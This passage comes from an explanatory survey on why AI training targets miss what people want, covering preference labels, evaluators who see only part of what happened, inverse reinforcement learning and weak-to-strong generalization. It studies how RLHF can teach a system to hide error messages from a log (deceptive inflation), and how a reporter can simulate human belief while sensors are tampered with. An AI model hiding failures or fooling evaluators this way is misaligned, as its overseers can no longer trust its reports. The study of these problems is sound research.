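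| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The helpfulness model often ranked the harmful response higher because that response did more of what the prompt asked. The harmlessness model nearly always ranked it lower but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both fell in between.

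The last four rows show the proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*. The reward model produces a range of possible scores for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities on a fixed scale. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that response. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness choices and 0.77 on the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 on the mixture. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels for the two instructions.

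The jailbreak rate rose slightly when the researchers only detected the disagreement. It fell when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalizes responses that some annotators would strongly reject. This cautious rule works when the objection should be respected, as it should for harmful answers. It would fail in the grant example, where the bottom of the range is −1 for including the grant information and 0 for leaving it out. So developers still have to decide which kind of disagreement they face.

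The size of a learned range also has no fixed meaning, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two rough labels per response, stating whether it is above a low and a high standard of quality, are enough to fix the means and standard deviations. Another limit is that separate ranges for each option don't record who holds which preference. If half of the users love option A and half love option B, the ranges are the same whether these are the same people or different people. Offering both options would please everyone if they are different people, but only half of the users if they are the same. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes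 this problem and instead learns a set of complete reward functions.

### Recovering the strength of a preference

If people choose with some random error, their choices contain information about how strong their preferences are, because people seldom err on a choice that matters greatly to them. Shirali and colleagues show how to use this information when every type of user judges the same pair.

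In the grant example, suppose each panel has five people, four who value the information at −1 and one who values it at 10, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each person's odds of choosing A are e raised to the power of their utility. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of the individual odds, e^(−1−1−1−1+10) = e⁶, or about 403 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 6, and dividing it by five gives the average utility, 1.2.

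The drawback is that only about one panel in 190 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of user, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right answer must discard every panel whose members disagree. If people always chose what they prefer, with no random error, no panel in this example would be unanimous.

They tested the method on the Anthropic data with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. A less demanding option is to record which pairs of choices came from the same person. This is enough to estimate how much users disagree and to correct part of the error. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), single comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, so rankings of three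 or more responses are necessary.

Only some extra signals are useful. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds information about how strong each preference is. When it measured strength by how much four annotators agreed on each pair, it matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. The time annotators took to answer was a poor signal on the same dataset.

Giving the reward model information about the person is the closest equivalent to adding the patient's weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a reward model that infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. This turns hidden context into an input, so a reward model can learn to score the grant information highly for one student and not for another. This method does not determine which answer a chatbot should give when it knows nothing about the user.

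### An evaluator who sees only the log

Sometimes the labeller lacks information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI system that sees everything in its environment and a human evaluator who sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the system to maximize how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator, which this section calls the behaviour's apparent value.

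The *overestimation error* is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the shortfall in the other direction. Lang and colleagues average both over everything a system does and define two failures relative to the best possible behaviour:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the system increases the overestimation error and so looks better.
- *Overjustification*: the system reduces the underestimation error but achieves less true value. A doctoral student does this by spending the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

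They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, any inferior behaviour that RLHF selects over the best one must show at least one of these failures. Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a behaviour with lower true value but higher apparent value than the best one must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

In their main example, an AI system installs a graphics driver, worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The system can also keep error messages out of the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log shows only the driver, the system may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 1 − 6 × suspicion, where suspicion is the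 probability they give to a hidden failure.

In the table's first case, the installation works 50% of the time and the suspicion is 50%. In the second, it works 10% of the time and the suspicion is 90%.

| Behaviour after installing the driver | First case: true value | First case: apparent value | Second case: true value | Second case: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
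| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the system should log errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator, so RLHF produces deceptive inflation. In the second case, the system should stop, but the evaluator would then suspect a hidden failure. RLHF therefore produces overjustification, in which the system attempts an installation that will probably fail just to produce an honest log.

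Making the evaluator more suspicious fixes only the first case, where the system no longer gains by hiding errors once suspicion exceeds 5/6. In the second case, lower suspicion makes the system hide errors and higher suspicion makes it attempt the doomed installation, so no level of suspicion gives the right result.

The obvious remedy is to show evaluators more of what happened. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to examine an agent's complete record, which reduced deception in small language models.

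### When feedback determines the goal

When evaluators cannot see everything, developers could try to model what the evaluators believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

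Even if we know exactly what the evaluator believes, the feedback may not be enough to determine what the evaluator values. Lang and colleagues prove that two sets of values produce identical choices if their expected values differ by the same constant under every belief the evaluator could form. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices depend only on a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, a value of 11 for each fits the choices exactly as well as 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off, but a system trained on the second pair would still hide errors.

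The outcome is different in another example, where the system installs a package that leaves no log message when it succeeds, and can choose to produce a verbose log, which the evaluator dislikes. The alternative values that would fit the feedback cannot come from adding up a fixed reward for each state, so the feedback determines the evaluator's values up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues simulated four cases from the two examples. Standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback left the values ambiguous, and they attributed the success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

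In practice, nobody can list what an evaluator believes about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of a smaller set of features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all the observations, cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to approximate the features that people use, but have not tested this.

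Evaluators may also misjudge the consequences of a conversation they have seen in full. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this by simulating what happens after a user acts on the AI's answer, so that the feedback can reflect the outcome.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

An AI system that knows more than its evaluators could tell them what they are missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train a system to do this. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model to predict what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and it selects actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly after such tampering, the model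 must represent the tampering somewhere in its computations.

The proposal is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the prediction model's information about the vault into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. On the simple cases, both give the same answers and so have the same loss. When a fake diamond looks perfect on camera, only the direct translator reports that it is fake.

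If people sometimes mislabel the training data, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 10 wrong because they miss a clue. The direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. The human simulator is then the training target itself, so this is a target gap. If every label is right, both fit the labels equally well, and learning the human simulator is goal misgeneralization. More examples of the same simple kind would also fit both.

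More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable security system might find actions that fool the new sensors too, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalise these arguments as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They consider AI systems that pursue their learned goal optimally under every change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes with a learnable pattern during training, every system that is optimal for the training reward simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

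The second theorem applies to training methods that don't favour any system over others that perform equally well. Real training does, so the outcome depends on whether it favours the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues think it might, because the prediction model already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer, but they see no guarantee. The theorems also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, which probably makes the problem look easier than it is.

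*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by giving the model the quality of the evaluation as an input. During training the model learns how answers vary with that quality, and in use the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The paper cites evidence that language models contain the necessary information, since signals in their internal computations can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. But no label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the labels of imperfect evaluators.

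## Could a perfect model of human behaviour supply the target?

Labellers disagree, and they often judge things they have only partly seen, so a developer might prefer to learn from what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, such as an expert driver's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Economists infer preferences from choices in a similar way, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two traditions together. A developer can then train an AI system on the inferred reward, hoping it will outperform the person it learned from or cope with situations that person never met.

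Paul Christiano imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The developer must use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* because the developer has far more data and computing power than any real project could, but he considered it wide open.

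With such a table, the class gap, the estimation error and the optimization error are all zero, as long as the training target is the person's behaviour. The only remaining error is the difference between what the person does and what they want.

### Where accuracy stops helping

Suppose the table shows that a woman driving home turns left at a certain junction on 90% of evenings and right on 10%, and that the left turn gets her home ten minutes sooner. A perfect predictor would give exactly these percentages, and a self-driving car that copied her would take the slow road one evening in ten. The right turns could be lapses, or she might sometimes like to drive along the river, and the percentages would be the same either way. To serve her better, the car would need to know which explanation is true, because it should always turn left in the first case and keep copying her in the second.

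Making a model of human behaviour more accurate therefore only helps a developer build an AI system that imitates a person. To improve on the person, the system needs a model of their mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour it should drop. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Developers usually choose the model that predicts behaviour better, but predictive accuracy doesn't show how to divide behaviour into good and bad parts.

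Simple models of human error work in narrow domains. For example, it is roughly right to assume that a driver wants to reach a destination and sometimes makes mistakes. Christiano doubted that such models would extend to designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain optimizes may not help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values.

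### One policy, many possible people

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) formalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

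Consider someone who smokes after every meal. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | How an AI system would help |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for smoking, −1 for not smoking | Keep cigarettes in the house |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for smoking, 1 for not smoking | Get rid of the cigarettes |
| Smokes whatever the reward | 0 for everything | No action is better than another |

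Many smokers would recognise the second row as a description of their habit, though an anti-rational planner sounds absurd as an account of a whole life.

For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. The table of behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Econometricians ran into the same problem when they tried to detect errors in recorded wages from the records alone.

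Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an existing result about how much reward an AI system can lose through this ignorance. Regret is the reward that a plan loses compared with the best plan available. Whatever plan the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose that under R the best plan earns 100 and the worst earns 0. A plan that earns 70 has a regret of 30. Under −R the same plan earns −70 and the best plan earns 0, so its regret is 70. The two regrets add up to 100 for any plan, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

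### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Many explanations often fit the same data, and scientists can usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this preference fails here. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

For any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward gives the policy. This takes only a few more lines of code, so K(π) can exceed K(p, R) by at most a small constant. A short program can also turn the policy into each pair in the smoker's table. For the rational pair, for instance, it sets the reward to 1 whenever the action is the one the policy would take. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

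The pair that most people would consider reasonable is probably much more complicated, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias. Mindermann and Armstrong present the greater complexity as a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable".

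The argument about opposite rewards in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) is the right pair, a planner that first reverses the sign of its input, combined with the reward −R, gives the same behaviour. This pair adds only two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. An appendix extends the results to measures that also count a program's running time.

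Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They use the term *normative assumptions* for these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

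Their poker example shows how such assumptions work. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. Observers could usually tell which goal she had by watching her play a hand where she knew Bob's cards, but they would still be assuming that she acts on her goals. Reading the algorithm in her head would help only if they knew what its variables meant.

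### A class gap that turns into a target gap

Real developers do not have the full table, and their models of people are far too simple. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt uses "misspecification" in the statistician's sense, to mean a class gap, and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in too few examples. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification.

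A misspecified model can still predict well, so the misspecification is harmless if prediction is the purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the model to infer a quantity inside it, the reward, which nobody observes.

Steinhardt's example is a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy. Customers want cold drinks on hot days, but the records leave out the temperature, which makes it hidden context. Suppose 80% of customers choose a cold drink on hot days and 20% do on cool days. If half the days are hot, cold drinks make up half of all choices, and the model infers that customers have no preference, although most of them do on any given day.

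The problem is worse if the records contain something that varies with the weather. Suppose the shop charges 2 dollars for a cold drink on hot days and 1.50 dollars on cool days. A standard choice model, in which the log-odds of buying are a constant plus a multiple of the price, fits these records perfectly. But it attributes the effect of temperature to price, so it gives price a large positive effect and predicts that about 98% of customers would choose the cold drink at 2.50 dollars.

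Suppose the shop trains an AI system to set prices that customers like, with the inferred taste as its reward. The missing temperature is a class gap in the customer model, which cannot represent how customers choose, and it causes a target gap in the pricing system. A larger pricing system would only get better at charging high prices. In general, a class gap in a model of people becomes a target gap in everything that developers train on its output.

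*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes the error caused by a limited model class from *behavioural misspecification*, in which the person makes decisions differently from how the model assumes. Under behavioural misspecification, the inferred reward is still well defined but may differ from the person's own.

In a companion post, Steinhardt and Evans collect cases where the model of human behaviour is wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes people know everything infers that they wanted a walk. In another case, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and starts on the last one. After six days, a model that allows only for random slips becomes very confident that she does not care about the task, while a model that also allows for a bias towards immediate comfort never becomes confident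 of this.

A model can predict someone's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they want. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal and a few small faults elsewhere could easily be less accurate.

Missing records cause similar trouble. A doctor's good decision can look poor if the data omit something the doctor saw. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions optimal.

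### How far off can the inferred reward be?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models of behaviour tolerate. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better actions with higher probability, and its "temperature" sets how random their choices are. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong temperature. If the reward only has to identify the best policies, the model also works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

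In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same researchers measure how large the errors can get. They define a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward almost any distance up to 1 from the true one. For example, a person who barely prefers left to right behaves almost identically to one who barely prefers right to left, although their preferences are opposite.

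Small errors in the model's parameters matter just as much. People value later rewards less, and models capture this with a discount factor that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed factor is wrong by any amount, the model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or stop in a town on the way. Two reward functions are identical except that the second adds 90,000 for reaching the town and subtracts 100,000 for the step after that. If the traveller's discount factor is 0.9, the change is worth 90,000 − 0.9 × 100,000 = 0, so the traveller behaves the same under both. For an algorithm that infers the reward from behaviour but assumes a discount factor of 0.9001, the change is worth 90,000 − 90,010 = −10. If the first function favours the town by only a few points, the second then favours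 the direct route. Since the behaviour is the same, the algorithm gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them.

A small error about how the world works has the same effect. Suppose that on a slippery floor a step to the right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each landing has the same average as −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal, so both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour. On a floor that isn't slippery, a step to the right always lands directly right, so it earns 1 under the first set and −1 under the second.

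These are worst-case results, so a guarantee fails if even one pair of reward functions violates it. Skalse and Abate note that prior knowledge can rule out some of these pairs. For example, if only one step in the environment gives a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct tiny biases that lead to very large errors, but these biases change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then assume, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become attractive again as that reward rises further. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the model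 of the person, so better models of people give better rewards. Small errors in the model also did little damage in their tests on grid puzzles and a Moon-landing game, including one test with human players.

Skalse and Abate reply that nobody has shown when the condition holds, and that sets of parameters differing only slightly can represent opposite preferences. Both results can be true, because everyday errors may do modest damage in small tasks even though no theorem guarantees this for human behaviour in general.

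The kind of error matters as well as its size. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), the algorithm's inferences were far worse when it treated every person as Boltzmann-rational than when it knew their type of irrationality. If a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off, the Boltzmann model implies that they hardly value the larger one.

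### Could a more capable learner find the right model of people?

In reply to Steinhardt's post, one commenter argues that learning human values is a research project in anthropology and needs a system that can do science. Such a system would try other models of people until one appeared well specified, rather than keep fitting a straight line to an obvious parabola. Another commenter doubts that people can be modelled this well, since a perfect model might have to include every neuron.

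The reply is a good one for the class gap. A capable learner would notice that drink sales follow the weather and look up the temperature. Researchers already enlarge their models in this way. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and studies someone who is still learning.

Steinhardt makes a similar proposal, that a good model should predict well in a wide range of situations that could have occurred, including ones where someone changes the price. Such a model has to be right about any part of a person's preferences that would affect their actions in one of those situations. But Christiano's table already contains all of these situations, and it does not resolve the ambiguity between planners and rewards.

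No learner can decide between two models by comparing them if both are compatible with the same policy, because they assign the same probability to any possible data. The learner ends up exactly as undecided between them as it began, and both will appear well specified.

Someone therefore has to supply labels for what counts as a mistake, or an assumption that stands in for them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a system can infer rewards when it has labels. The paper trains a network on behaviour from tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the reward directly from behaviour, with no model of how people plan. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the reward inferred from these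 gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for training on the true reward and zero or less for standard imitation methods. The method also worked when demonstrators always reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could still be inferred from their errors.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this approach does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that the network's class contains the best prediction and the people it is used on behave like the people it was trained on. The known rewards, which serve the same purpose as the payslips in the wage survey, came from a simulator, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to obtain them elsewhere. A developer could give volunteers a goal, such as winning a game, and record how they fall short of it. To use the result on people's own goals, the developer would have to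 assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in life as in games.

Language models may be an easier source of the target, since they can often predict what people would call a mistake. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) says she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards. She notes that Google's Gemini can infer that the owner probably cares about it. Her concern now is that developers do not use this information as the training target and have no reliable way to extract it. She described asking a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real happiness were too difficult to bring about. It answered yes when limited to one word, but no when it also had to explain itself.

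Newer models may be more consistent, but a perfectly accurate one would reproduce the inconsistency of the people it predicts. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A developer who used predictions of these assessments as labels would have to choose the order of the questions.

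## Does a more capable model copy the errors in its labels?

Whether a capable model copies the errors in its labels depends on whether those errors are random or systematic. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and 20% of them are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the training target gives the right answer a probability of 80% on every input, so a perfect learner that picks the more probable answer is always right. It agrees with only 80% of the labels, because nobody can predict which ones are flipped. If instead the labellers are always wrong on the same fifth of the inputs, perhaps because they share a misconception, a perfect learner agrees with every label and is right 80% of the time.

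Developers usually score a model on labels they kept out of training, and these come from the same source as the training labels. If the labels are systematically wrong on one in five inputs, a model that gives only true answers scores 80%, while a model that copies the errors scores 100%. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model would therefore discard the correct one. To notice this, the developer has to compare the labels with better evidence, as economists did with payroll records and as audits of datasets do.

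Real labels contain both kinds of error. A learner that always picks the most probable answer is right about an input only if most of the labels for that input are right, as with the statements about antibiotics and colds.

### Networks that fit random labels

A network can fit random labels even though they have no pattern to learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random class. A standard image network with about 1.6 million parameters still matched all the training labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about what guessing gives, compared with 86% after training on the true labels. Another network matched 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes, using the same settings as for true labels. Training on random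 labels took only slightly longer than training on true ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can give any labels to any n different inputs of d numbers each. They choose a direction along which the inputs all have different positions, which takes d parameters, and sort the inputs along it. Unit j outputs zero until just before the jth input and rises from there. The first input activates only the first unit, so we can choose that unit's weight to produce the first label. The second input activates the first two units, so we can choose the second unit's weight to correct the remaining error. This continues up to the last input. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, with 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 parameters are enough.

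Capacity alone therefore does not make a model reject wrong labels. But a network that has memorised random labels has learned no rule it could apply to new inputs, so these experiments concern the estimation error more than the target gap. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the error on new images rose steadily with the corrupted share. For example, if 20% of yes-or-no labels are randomly wrong, a simple learner that gives each new input the label of the most similar training example is right at most 80% of the time. More examples and a looser fit would remove this loss, but they would not correct a misconception that all the labellers share.

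*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the experiments that the model class is not simple, yet the same networks generalise well from real labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual methods for discouraging complicated fits often helped but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. So the preference for sensible answers must come from something other than limited capacity.

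### Students that beat their teachers

The best evidence that capable models do more than copy comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak models as stand-ins for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

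(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

so it is 0 if the student only equals its teacher and 1 if it does as well as if every label had been correct. In one image experiment the teacher classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 42%.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. With the weakest teacher, the median was about 25%. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they disagreed with the label, raised that median to nearly 80%.

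Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, and larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller ones. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging because predicting which answers people prefer is the task closest to what alignment needs.

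Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has the relevant concept from pretraining, so the labels only have to identify it. The kind of error in the labels also matters. When they flipped labels at random to match a weak model's accuracy, the students did much better than the labels. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, the student barely improved on the teacher. In the extreme case, they wrote the teacher's answer into each question, and the average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

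If a teacher's mistakes are easy to predict, prior knowledge of the truth only delays a model's imitation of them. Suppose an ideal learner has two explanations for its labels. Either they are the truth with 20% random errors, or they are whatever this particular teacher would answer, which the learner can predict with 99% confidence. Suppose also that pretraining favours the first explanation at odds of a million to one. If the teacher's errors are systematic, each correct label multiplies the odds of the second explanation by 0.99/0.8 = 1.24, and each wrong label multiplies them by 0.99/0.2 = 4.95. With one wrong label in five, the second explanation becomes more likely than the first after about 28 labels, or after about 56 if pretraining had favoured the first at a trillion to one. Neural networks are far from ideal learners and may need many more labels.

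Burns and colleagues point out that a student trained on unlimited data should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. The experiments showed the beginning of this. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

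Yet larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues raise a major caveat. Their students had little training in predicting the outputs of small language models, whereas large language models are trained extensively to predict what people write. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for them to copy.

### What later work adds

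Later experiments confirm that a student model can outperform the teacher that labelled its data, and that this gain has a limit. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a small network trained on 75 of its teacher's labels fitted them all and did no better than the teacher. With 2,000 labels it overtook the teacher, and with 20,000 it did well early but got worse as training continued. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites the same pattern in large studies of language models, where adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminates the gain even if the student is much larger.

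Theoretical results on this question can seem to conflict because they depend on how long the student trains. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple networks and find conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. Under other stopping times and target functions, there is no improvement. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels does not converge to the right function. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long.

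A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to a student. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), that value depends on which of the teacher's errors the student inherits, so the best teacher for one student may not be the best for another. The data also affect how much the student gains. Suppose most photographs of cows show grass and a minority show sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, prove that with enough labels the student outperforms the teacher if the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and in the images the teacher labels. The gain shrinks as the squared difference between the shares grows. *Trust Functions* (2026), a review of the field, finds that students trained on a teacher's labels still do worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do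 the most damage when the data distribution shifts.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks the agents had not used to develop it.

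These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. Those scores helped select the method, and a developer who has only weak labels would not have them.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, within the noise. The method combines the strong model's own prediction with an estimate of how often the teacher errs. If the model gives response A a 90% chance of being better than B, and a teacher that is wrong 30% of the time prefers B, Bayes' rule still gives A a probability of 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the model starts at 50%, A drops to 30% and the method follows the label. Wen and colleagues report that on the production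 data the base model's predictions were too weak to correct much. They suspect they failed to elicit those predictions well, and they tried only a simple way of doing so.

As of late 2026, weak-to-strong generalization occurs on many tasks, but it can't be relied on where the model doesn't already make confident predictions of its own.

### Rewards that a stronger agent can exploit

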